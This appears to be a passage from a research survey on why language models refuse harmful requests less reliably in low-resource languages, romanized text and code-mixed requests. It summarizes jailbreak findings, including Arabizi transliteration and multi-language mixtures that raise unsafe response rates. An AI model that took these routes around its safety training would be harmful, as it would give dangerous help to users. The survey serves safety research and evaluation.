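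The results from Aziz and colleagues may be too optimistic for a related reason. PolyRefuse's harmful requests come from safety tests, and its harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two groups differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so a direction could separate them partly by topic. A model that recognized only a few words in a Yoruba request might still distinguish a question about weapons from one about cooking.

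*Minionese* avoids much of this problem by replacing only the harmful phrases in each request. The AUC was still at least 0.85 in 13 languages, including English, Hindi and Swahili. But in Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5 in the late layers of all three models tested. Each language had its own trained classifier, so a poor match with English cannot explain the drop. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless requests overlapped almost completely at every layer. Models may therefore fail to recognize harm in some of the languages with the least text, even if in Swahili they recognize it but still refuse too rarely.

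The Yoruba results might differ from those of Aziz and colleagues because they measured the middle layers, and the collapse was in the late layers. The conflict over Swahili in Llama is harder to explain. *Minionese* reports almost no gap between harmful and harmless Swahili requests along its main refusal direction, while Oppong and colleagues found their strongest signal with that same language and model. Scoring matched requests at every layer of these models, with both the English direction and the pooled one, would probably settle most of these disputes.

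### Moving the threshold

If the harm signal is present but weak, a developer can lower the score at which the model refuses, without changing its weights. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.75 would catch 93% of the harmful requests in the second language and wrongly flag 7% of the harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues tried this in six low-resource languages. They first set the threshold using a few labeled examples in the target language and tested how well the scores classified requests. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests often improved the classification. With so few, moving the threshold on the shared direction usually worked better than computing a new direction for the language.

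They then used the classifier to change the models' behavior. They strengthened the harmfulness direction in the model's activations when the classifier labeled a request harmful, and suppressed that direction when it labeled a request harmless. The final classifier combined up to ten directions from the high-resource languages. The table gives the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, in percentage points, averaged over the six languages.

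| Model | As released | No target-language examples | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any examples in the target language. Llama got worse without these examples but improved a lot when they were added, so its scores seem to shift between languages in a way that can't be predicted from high-resource examples. With 64 examples per target language, the average harmful refusal rate across the three models rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the harmless refusal rate rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. This is a large gain for so few examples, but harmful refusal is still far less frequent than in high-resource languages.

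The examples do not always have to be in the target language. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others. Its average F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, fell only from 0.912 on the same language to 0.908 on the others. In Llama, the same change of language lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.628.

The method worked on machine-translated requests and also on requests that people had written or edited for Indonesian settings, in Indonesian and three of the country's regional languages. On the latter, refusal of harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama.

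Strengthening the direction for every request can make a model refuse harmless ones. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) strengthened the English direction in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa without first classifying the requests. Refusals rose in all four languages, but one Llama model also refused nearly every harmless request. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, most of the apparent refusals checked by hand were statements that the model was unsure of the language.

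Faruna also reports that the method mostly reduced refusals in Arabic, and attributes this to a mismatch between the Arabic and English directions. That conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who increased refusal in Arabic by adding the English direction. Faruna's Arabic figures are also doubtful because they put the refusal rate of the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B at 11%, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% for the same model on different requests.

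### When recognizing harm is not enough

The model still did not refuse some harmful requests after the classifier had flagged them and the direction had been strengthened. Aziz and colleagues divided the remaining failures into requests the classifier missed and requests it flagged but the model did not refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the request | Classifier caught it, but the model did not refuse |
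|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

A better threshold could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only about a third of Qwen's. Amharic is the clearest case. Of all harmful Amharic requests, the classifier caught 83.6% in Qwen, but Qwen refused only 32.2%.

Some of these failures may be garbled replies, which the grader counted as non-refusals. Native speakers who worked with Oppong and colleagues found severe corruption in Qwen's Amharic output, which more Amharic pretraining data might well fix.

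The link between recognition and refusal may also be partly specific to each language. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They compared harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the model, the directions separating harmful from harmless requests in the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English direction. But the differences between harmful and harmless requests were shorter in the Indian languages, at 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English. By the formula for retained signal, the Indian languages keep about 53% to 60% of the English signal.

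The activity that accompanied an actual refusal was almost unrelated to this direction and appeared mainly in the late layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. By the last layer, the overlap was at most two. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this could be why refusal fails in one language and works in another, but they did not test it by changing the overlap.

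Recognition still influenced the outcome. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the same account may not hold for models that answer directly.

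### How much text does recognition require?

These results weaken the case for collecting more pretraining text in languages where a model already recognizes harm. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests as released and 96.7% after calibration with 64 examples, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.0% to 3.6%. A developer could prepare 64 examples in a day or two, whereas new pretraining text might require hundreds of millions of tokens. Calibration requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model.

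But calibration can only use a signal the model already has, and that signal most likely comes from pretraining. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap in Guaraní, no threshold will separate them, and the model would have to learn more of the language first. More pretraining text could also strengthen a weak signal. In the worked example, raising the average score of harmful requests from 1.5 to 6 would make the model refuse most of them at the original threshold.

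The strong signal in Sarvam-30B may reflect such an effect. Its developers built it for Indian languages, while the models that retained under 10% of the signal in African languages were not built for those languages. But the two studies used different models, requests and layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A direct test would measure the signal before and after a model trains on new text. AfriqueQwen and its base model would be convenient to compare. Oppong and colleagues plotted AfriqueQwen's activations but did not report its retained signal or compare it with the base model. If the signal were stronger in AfriqueQwen than in its base model for Hausa and Swahili but not for Twi, the added text would be the likely reason. The comparison would test only recognition, because neither model has been trained to refuse.

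## Tokenizers, scripts and romanized text

Tokenizers tend to split text in low-resource languages into many small pieces. Weak refusal in Amharic or Khmer could therefore come partly from the tokenizer or the script, even if the model was trained on a fair amount of text in that language.

### How a tokenizer learns to cut words

Many current models use a tokenization method called byte-pair encoding. A program divides a sample of text into chunks, roughly one per word, and treats each chunk as a string of bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in the sample, merges that pair into a new token, and counts again. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" and "e" soon afterwards. The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen by the developer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.

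A word becomes a single token only if it is common enough in the sample for the tokenizer to learn every merge it needs. Each Sinhala or Amharic character takes three bytes, so it needs two merges to become one token. If the sample contains almost no Sinhala, the tokenizer may never learn those merges, and a five-character word could take up to 15 tokens. Swahili has an advantage because it uses the Latin alphabet, so the tokenizer can reuse letter groups that are common in English.

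*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for 14 tokenizers on the same sentences in English and Nepali. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 1.24 tokens per word in English and 3.76 in Nepali. The figures are 1.26 and 6.57 for Qwen2.5's tokenizer, and 1.23 and 2.32 for GPT-4o's. According to earlier work cited in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), the number of tokens needed for the same text can vary between languages by a factor of 2 to 15.

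The average English token in Qwen2.5 is nearly five bytes long, often a whole word. The average Nepali token is 2.77 bytes long, slightly less than one character of the Nepali script, so the model has to build the meaning of a Nepali word from pieces that mean nothing by themselves.

High fertility also makes token counts a misleading measure of training text. A billion tokens of Nepali contain about 430 million words with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but only about 150 million with Qwen2.5's.

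Fertility is a crude measure in other ways. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that it cannot distinguish word splits that suit a language's grammar from those caused by a poor tokenizer vocabulary. It also requires a word count, which usually relies on spaces, but Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put spaces between words.

### Too little text, or a bad rule?

Having little pretraining text in a language can weaken refusal because the tokenizer has fewer chances to learn whole words and the model has fewer examples from which to learn what the words mean. A correlation between the amount of text and refusal cannot show how much each effect contributes.

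Controlling for fertility in the statistical analysis only partly helps, because if scarce text causes high fertility, the control also removes some of the effect of the amount of text. Cases where fertility is high for some other reason are the most useful, and Regmi and colleagues found one.

A tokenizer built for English and Nepali needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Its developers assumed it needed more Nepali text and twice retrained it on a sample with a larger share of Nepali, but this had no effect. The cause was the rule that divides text into chunks. Under this rule, which dates from OpenAI's GPT-2, a word is an unbroken run of letters. Nepali writes most of its vowels as marks attached to consonants, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts Nepali words at every vowel sign. The tokenizer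 cannot merge characters across chunks, so training it on more Nepali does not remove the cuts.

To confirm this, Regmi and colleagues trained tokenizers on samples ranging from 5% to 95% Nepali. Across that range, fertility changed by only 1.7% under the old rule, but by 33.9% under a corrected rule that keeps vowel signs inside words. In a matched pair of tokenizers trained on the same text, the correction cut Nepali fertility from 4.78 to 1.58 and raised English fertility by 2.1%.

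The researchers also trained small language models that differed only in their tokenizers. With equal computing power, the model with the corrected tokenizer predicted Nepali text 4.43% better on a standard measure, a modest gain compared with the threefold drop in fertility. They did not test refusal.

Among the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Regmi and colleagues found that 63.3% of those they could classify still use the old rule. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 don't, but DeepSeek-V3's needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, probably because its training sample contained little text in the Nepali script. High fertility can therefore come from either the old rule or a lack of training text in the script.

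### Does fertility predict refusal?

There is little direct evidence, but a rough check is possible because Regmi and colleagues measured the tokenizers used by the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested.

| Model family | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Nepali word | Harmful requests refused in six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 6.57 | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 | 32.5% |
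| Gemma 2 | 1.28 | 3.13 | 70.3% |

The models rank as they would if fragmentation weakened refusal, but the sizes of the differences don't fit that explanation. Qwen needs far more tokens than Llama but refuses almost as often. Llama and Gemma have similar fertility, yet Gemma refuses more than twice as often. Nepali is also only a stand-in, since it is not one of the six languages.

The vowel-sign rule offers a better test of whether tokenization affects refusal. Qwen's and Llama's tokenizers both use the rule, which breaks up Thai and Khmer text badly. It doesn't affect Amharic, because Unicode stores each Amharic character, vowel included, as a single letter. Both models refused most harmful requests in Thai, fewer than half in Khmer and under 10% in Amharic. Qwen's rate in Thai is almost the same as in Arabic, which the rule normally leaves intact. If breaking up the text did much damage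 to refusal, the rate should be low in Thai and Amharic should have an advantage.

Thai has far more text online than Khmer or Amharic, so this pattern fits an effect of data volume much better than an effect of how the tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer could still be part of the problem in Amharic, which it may fragment badly because there is little Amharic text. But a model can evidently refuse reliably in a language its tokenizer handles badly if it has learned the language from enough text.

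Shah and colleagues give the tokenizer a much larger role. They tested how readily six models agree with users in 38 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, resource tier alone accounted for 32% of the variation between languages, while tier, language family and script together accounted for 61%. The models agreed most readily in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which each have their own script. The researchers suggest that words the tokenizer splits into fragments fail to trigger the refusals a model learned in safety training.

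Shah and colleagues' main support for this is Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. It favored agreement in 20.5% of cases in the high-resource tier and 19.5% in the low-resource tier, which includes Hindi and Tamil. In the lowest tier, which includes Khmer and Lao, the figure was 56.8%. They credit the tokenizer and call this causal evidence, which is too strong because Sarvam-M also had specialized training data for Indian languages.

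The fertility measure is also flawed because it counts tokens per space-separated word, which inflates the figures for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the languages with the worst results. The gain from adding language family and script is hard to interpret too. With only 38 languages, many of the scripts are used by just one or two, and a regression will fit better with so many extra categories whether or not they matter.

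*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* avoids the problem with spaces by counting tokens per character, and it analyzes fertility and crawl share together. The researchers compared Qwen3-32B's internal activity when it answered as its usual self and when it played a character. They call the difference the assistant axis. For each of 31 languages, they computed this axis and measured its length, which reflects how clearly the two states differ, and its similarity to the English axis.

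Languages with higher fertility had shorter axes (correlation −0.755) that were less similar to the English axis (−0.875). When the researchers controlled for crawl share, fertility no longer predicted axis length (p = 0.544), but it still predicted similarity about as strongly as crawl share did. Crawl share still predicted both measures when they controlled for fertility. The amount of text therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on the tokenizer. Controlling for fertility may even understate the effect of text volume, because scarce text is one cause of high fertility. However, the study measured the model's persona and did not examine how fertility relates to refusal.

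*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, rules out gaps in script coverage as the reason that safety varies between languages. Its evidence is that the tokenizers of two older models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, could encode every character. This shows only that they have some token for everything, which is always true of a byte-level tokenizer, even when it splits every word into tiny pieces. Also, none of the chatbots in the benchmark's refusal results uses either tokenizer.

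Experiments suggest that splitting the same text into different tokens can change whether a model refuses. Fragmentation is therefore a plausible cause of some of the gap in refusal between languages, but nobody has shown that it explains much of that gap.

### Changing the tokenizer and keeping the language

The direct test would be to give a model a better tokenizer for one language, keep everything else the same, and compare refusals. Several teams have done the first step, changing the tokenizer. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025) replaced Mistral-7B's tokenizer with one built for Italian and English, which lowered Italian fertility from 1.88 to 1.39 on web text. In one of their methods, each new token's representation starts as the average of the representations of the old tokens that used to spell it.

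Switching tokenizers lowered the model's scores at first. After 200 training steps on Italian and English text, it averaged 64.3 on six Italian tests, compared with 66.6 for a copy that kept the old tokenizer and had the same training. After 2,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, it averaged 66.9, higher than the original model's 65.4. Moroni and colleagues did not measure refusal. Italian is also a mild test of switching tokenizers, because Mistral's tokenizer already handled it fairly well.

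Tokenizers have more room for improvement in Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that extending the vocabulary cut fertility from 3.61 to 1.91 in Gujarati and from 2.05 to 1.66 in Hindi.

Lower fertility does not always produce a better model. In *TokEval* (2026), which presents a set of tests for tokenizers, researchers narrowed a tokenizer's training sample from 30 languages to six high-resource ones. Models with the narrower tokenizer predicted text slightly better on average across all the test languages, even though that tokenizer covered most of them less well. Lowering fertility in Khmer may therefore not make a model understand Khmer better, let alone refuse more often in it.

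The study closest to the design needed also changes the script. In *ROMANSETU*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama 2 on about 500 million words in each of five Indian languages, along with English. They trained one copy on text in the usual scripts and another on the same text in Latin letters. Romanization cut fertility, the average number of tokens per word, from 7.36 to 2.98 in Hindi and from 18.44 to 3.39 in Gujarati. The romanized copy matched or outperformed the other on many language tasks.

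Husain and colleagues tested only language ability, not refusal. Both copies learned from the same words, so a difference in refusal between them could not come from the volume of text. If researchers fine-tuned both on the same English refusals and the romanized copy refused far more often, the tokenizer and script would be an important part of the explanation. If the two refused about equally often, a developer would have less reason to rebuild the tokenizer before collecting more text.

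### Languages with two scripts

Script is a confound even apart from tokenization. Four of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) have scripts that few or no other major languages use. A model can carry over less from English to such a language because the two share few tokens. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting text between scripts, calls this the script barrier, which can separate even related languages such as Turkish and Uyghur.

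Script cannot fully explain the weak refusal, since refusal was almost as weak in Swahili and Yoruba, which are usually written in Latin script. Comparing refusal in a single language written in two scripts would better isolate the effect of script.

Persian and Tajik are nearly the same language written in two scripts, Arabic and Cyrillic. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused harmful requests in Tajik, but did not test Persian. Even a Persian result would not show whether script caused any difference, because Tajik also has far less text online, more Russian loanwords and probably less safety data. Cyrillic itself is unlikely to be the cause, since the same model refused most harmful requests in Belarusian, which also uses it. Converting the Tajik requests into the Persian script and testing both versions would be more informative than comparing Tajik with Persian.

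Hindi and Urdu are useful for comparing scripts because their speakers can largely understand each other in everyday conversation, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in these and ten other South Asian languages. For the script comparison, the researchers surrounded harmless Wikipedia passages with the kind of instructions that attackers use. Each model had to label its response as complying, refusing or abstaining, and every "comply" counted as a successful attack.

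| Language | Own script | Latin letters | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.0% | 39.4% | 50.5% |
| Urdu | 80.0% | 36.9% | 36.4% |

The two languages differ by 5 percentage points in their own scripts. In Latin letters, where they look much more alike, they differ by 2.5 points in the other direction. The differences between Devanagari and the Arabic script have little effect on this measure.

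The comparison still does not isolate the effect of script. Formal Hindi borrows from Sanskrit, while formal Urdu borrows from Persian and Arabic, and encyclopedia articles use many formal words. The passages came from each language's own Wikipedia, so their content differed too. Hindi also has more text online than Urdu. These differences could easily hide an effect of script or make one appear where none exists. The figures are also not unsafe response rates, because the underlying tasks were harmless.

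### Latin letters inside the model

Romanized text is common because many people find it easier to type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Models also seem to use something like it internally. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When Llama 2 translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, fragments of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari form did.

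The researchers also tested whether the model represents a word's meaning differently depending on its script. They took the activations for a word such as "elephant" from one translation task and inserted them into another, where the model was translating a different word. The model then tended to write "elephant" in the second task's output language. This worked about equally well whether the original word was in its native script or in Latin letters, so the model appears to represent the meaning similarly in both.

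Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found the same Latin-letter forms in newer models when the models converted words from one non-Latin script to another. They also compared activations for the same sentences written in two scripts, in both Hindi and Arabic, and found that the two versions became easier to tell apart in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing five attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, was enough to switch the output from Latin letters to Devanagari. They found no similarly small set of heads that switched it from Devanagari to Latin letters. They conclude that models treat Latin script as a kind of default and produce other scripts through dedicated components.

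These findings lead to opposite predictions about refusal. If refusal depends mainly on meaning, a model should refuse a romanized request at least as often as the same request in its native script. It might refuse the romanized request more often, because romanized text has lower fertility and Husain and colleagues found that its representations are closer to English ones. Refusal learned in English would then transfer to it more easily.

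The other prediction is that romanized requests weaken refusal. The model's representations of the two scripts diverge in the later layers, where most of the activity that accompanies refusal appears in Sarvam-30B. Safety examples in Hindi or Arabic probably use the standard script, and Jayakumar and colleagues warn that a model may treat different scripts as different kinds of text, so that training in the formal script does not protect against requests in the informal one. Romanization also loses information. Different words can end up with the same spelling, and a single word can be spelled several ways.

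The internal evidence is inconclusive because much of it comes from models generating single words, while a refusal depends first on how the model processes a whole request.

### Tests of romanized requests

In *IndicJR*, romanization lowered models' compliance rate in each of the 12 languages. The average fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters, and was 48.8% for a mixture of the two. The drop was 64 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 9 for GPT-4o, while Qwen 1.5 and the Indian model Sarvam-1 hardly changed.

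This may not support the prediction that romanized text strengthens refusal, because the measure cannot distinguish refusal from failure to understand the text. The researchers recorded a response as an abstention if its label was missing or malformed, so a model that could not understand the romanized text would look safer. The task being refused is also harmless. The benchmark contains plainly harmful requests, but the published comparison of scripts does not use them.

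Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop partly to tokenization. They report correlations of about 0.28 to 0.32 with the share of Latin letters in a request, and of about −0.29 to −0.32 with its number of bytes per character. Neither property measures fertility. Latin letters take fewer bytes than Indic characters, so the two correlations are nearly the same finding. Even the strongest would account for only about a tenth of the variation (0.32² = 0.10).

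An older study did use harmful requests, and its results point the other way. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reports that GPT-4 directly refused 92.1% of requests in Arabic script but only 13.3% of the same requests transcribed into Latin letters. Harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 12.1%. The other three quarters of replies to the transcribed requests were translations of the request, misunderstandings, or softer refusals that came with advice. Claude 3's direct refusals also fell, from 98.5% to 45.6% in one informal spelling.

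These now outdated models clearly refused less often, but far fewer of the lost refusals became harmful answers than the first pair of figures suggests.

The most careful comparison of scripts, *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers had sent to an Indian health organization. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. Eight models labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. They did 8.6% worse on romanized messages on average, and the gap reached 24 points for some combinations of model and language.

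| How the four best models labeled messages | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labeled as emergencies | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergencies labeled as non-emergencies | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies labeled as too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergencies labeled as too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models caught almost as many emergencies in Latin letters as in native script, and they were less likely to dismiss an emergency as routine. Most of the loss in performance came from messages that they wrongly called too vague. This resembles the Arabic results, where many replies to romanized requests were neither clear refusals nor harmful answers. It also suggests that the models in *IndicJR* may comply less with romanized text because they are less sure what it says.

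Real romanized messages might differ in content from native-script ones, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 English medical prompts into each language in both scripts. The average gap between scripts on these translations was 5.4 points. Converting the real romanized messages back into their native scripts removed most of the gap. One Qwen3 model's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost equal to its 78.2 on messages originally written in native script. These tests vary the script while holding language and content nearly constant, and none of the refusal studies isolates the effect of script as well as they do.

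Part of the gap remained even when the model understood the message. Khullar and colleagues had another AI model read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and kept only the prompts that Qwen had understood in both scripts. On these prompts, Qwen scored 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Latin letters. In Hindi, 92% of the errors on romanized prompts came after the model had understood them, compared with about 31% in Kannada and Telugu. The same split between understanding a request and acting on it appears in research on refusal. More pretraining text might help a model understand romanized Kannada, but understanding does not seem to be the main obstacle in Hindi.

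Developers could convert romanized requests into the native script before a safety check, but converting every message may make the check worse. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each message and reason about it before choosing a label, the share of romanized emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Converting only the messages it had first called too vague raised the share to 69.3%. Nobody has reported a similar test for harmful requests.

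### Text that language counts miss

In the health study, 702 of the 860 Hindi messages (82%) and 73% of the Telugu messages were in Latin letters. Safety benchmarks generally translate harmful requests into the standard script, so they may leave out the form that most people use when they write to a chatbot in these languages.

Published crawl shares also seldom list romanized text separately, and language identification programs may mistake romanized Hindi for another language or fail to identify it. Husain et al. and Jayakumar et al. both suggest that pretraining data contains some of this informal text by accident, but nobody knows how much. A model may therefore have learned from more Hindi than its crawl share indicates, and a developer who adds Hindi books and news may be adding very little of the romanized Hindi that users type.

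## Requests that mix languages

Many bilingual people use two languages in the same sentence, which linguists call code-mixing or code-switching. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as the usual way of typing for hundreds of millions of people. People in Kazakhstan mix Kazakh and Russian in much the same way. According to the survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao et al., 2026), one language normally supplies the grammar, and the other supplies words and phrases. The survey also covers "hyper-mixed" text, which researchers create to stress-test a model's safety. Unlike anything people say in conversation, some of this text combines ten languages in one request.

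Mixed-language requests complicate the idea that more pretraining text improves refusal. A model may have learned from plenty of Hindi and English but very little Hinglish, which mixes the two, and its safety examples probably include even less. The amount of Hindi and English text would then be a poor predictor of how the model handles requests in Hinglish.

### How rare mixed text is

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 240 billion tokens of web text in English, German, Spanish and French. Only about 2% of the tokens came from documents that combined English with one of the other languages. In 72% of those documents, both languages were part of the same discussion, and the rest were translations or unrelated fragments. Text that mixed languages within one discussion therefore made up about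 1.4% of the total. Even this figure overstates everyday mixing, because it includes English articles that quote a line of French.

Shao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with and without these documents. Removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, but changed scores on understanding and reasoning by at most 4%. Restoring only the mixed documents raised the translation score to 12.4, while restoring only the translated ones raised it to 20.2. Models can evidently connect two languages without seeing them mixed. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which studied English and Chinese, instead describes natural code-switching as crucial to cross-lingual transfer. Shao and colleagues did not test refusal, so their results don't show whether a model that refuses in both English and French also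 refuses when a user mixes them.

### Ten languages in one request

The best-known safety test uses very artificial mixtures. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail requests. The mixed requests contained about eight languages on average, and English made up a fifth of the tokens. The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 and published detailed rates for six. GPT-4o graded whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

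| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Javanese | Unsafe, mixture | Understood, Javanese | Understood, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 59.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 54.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 68.3% | 85.1% |
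| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 63.2% | 74.4% |

The mixture more than doubled the average unsafe response rate compared with English, but Javanese alone produced almost three quarters of that increase. The mixture also contained Bengali and Swahili, so its effect may come more from the languages themselves than from mixing them. (The paper's headline figure of 46.7% more harmful answers does not follow from these rates.)

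Claude 3 Sonnet was the main exception. Yoo, Yang and Lee suspect that its training included many of the MultiJail requests, because most of them came from a dataset that Anthropic published.

The researchers also tested whether the languages' resource levels matter. They made mixtures from different sets of languages and scored English 0, high-resource languages 1, medium-resource languages 2 and low-resource languages 3. For mixtures of six languages, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B gave more harmful answers as the total score rose from 7 to 15.

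The presence of English changes along with the score, since every mixture that scores 7 or 8 must include English and none that scores 14 or 15 can. The rise could therefore come from losing English, the main language of safety training, as easily as from adding languages with little text. Comparing only mixtures that include English would help separate the two explanations.

### English mixed with one other language

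Mixtures of two languages are closer to ordinary speech. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, generated requests that were about 60% in one of ten languages, such as Hindi or Spanish, and the rest in English. One set covered widely recognized harms and the other local sensitivities, such as caste. The table gives the average unsafe response rates of three open models, with responses again graded by GPT-4o.

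| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The increases on the general set are very large but hard to interpret. The study has no rates for requests entirely in Hindi or Spanish, so its results don't separate the effect of mixing languages from that of leaving English. The published Hindi examples are also in Latin letters, which adds a change of script. The researchers probably calculated the English and mixed rates differently, because every English rate on the general set corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 74, but only one of the 30 mixed rates does.

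To find out why safety dropped, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word in a request influenced the reply. They ranked the words by influence and compared each one with its counterpart in the mixed request:

loss of influence = (1 ÷ rank in the English request) − (1 ÷ rank in the mixed request)

If the most influential word in an English request ranks fourth in the mixed-language version, its loss of influence is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Words that signal harm lost a lot of influence when a model replied safely to the English request but harmfully to the mixed one, and little when both replies were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models no longer detected the danger.

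A second experiment, which kept the requests in English and translated only a few words, complicates this explanation. Translating the single most toxic word into Bengali gave Mistral an unsafe response rate of 28%, compared with 64% for the full mixture. Translating less toxic words instead gave an average of 64% to 65% across the ten languages, not far below the 72% for full mixtures. If models fail because they lose the English warning words, translating those words should have raised the unsafe response rate the most.

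Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. The translations may also have made the requests milder. In one of their examples, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, and Mistral answered a question about mad people.

### Kazakh and Russian

Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025), in *Qorǵau*, provide the comparison that the attribution study lacks. They took 500 harmful questions that they had in both Kazakh and Russian and wrote a third version of each, mixing the two languages as people in Kazakhstan do. The table gives the unsafe response rates.

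| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.0% | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| YandexGPT | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Mixing languages was the least safe condition only for Llama. For GPT-4o and Claude, the safety of the mixed condition fell between that of the two single-language conditions, as it would if mixing had no effect of its own. For YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, the mixed condition was the safest of the three.

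Goloburda and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is weaker in Kazakh and that the Russian words help it produce a fuller harmful answer. They suggest that YandexGPT may process the mixed text too poorly to produce a harmful answer. Both explanations are plausible, but they didn't test either one.

The differences for GPT-4o and Claude are under 4 percentage points and may not be real, since GPT-4o, which graded the replies, agreed with human raters on about 90% of Kazakh and Russian replies. Llama's increase is more convincing. It gave 36 more unsafe replies to mixed-language requests than to Kazakh ones, and 52 more than to Russian ones.

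### Spoken requests and a check on comprehension

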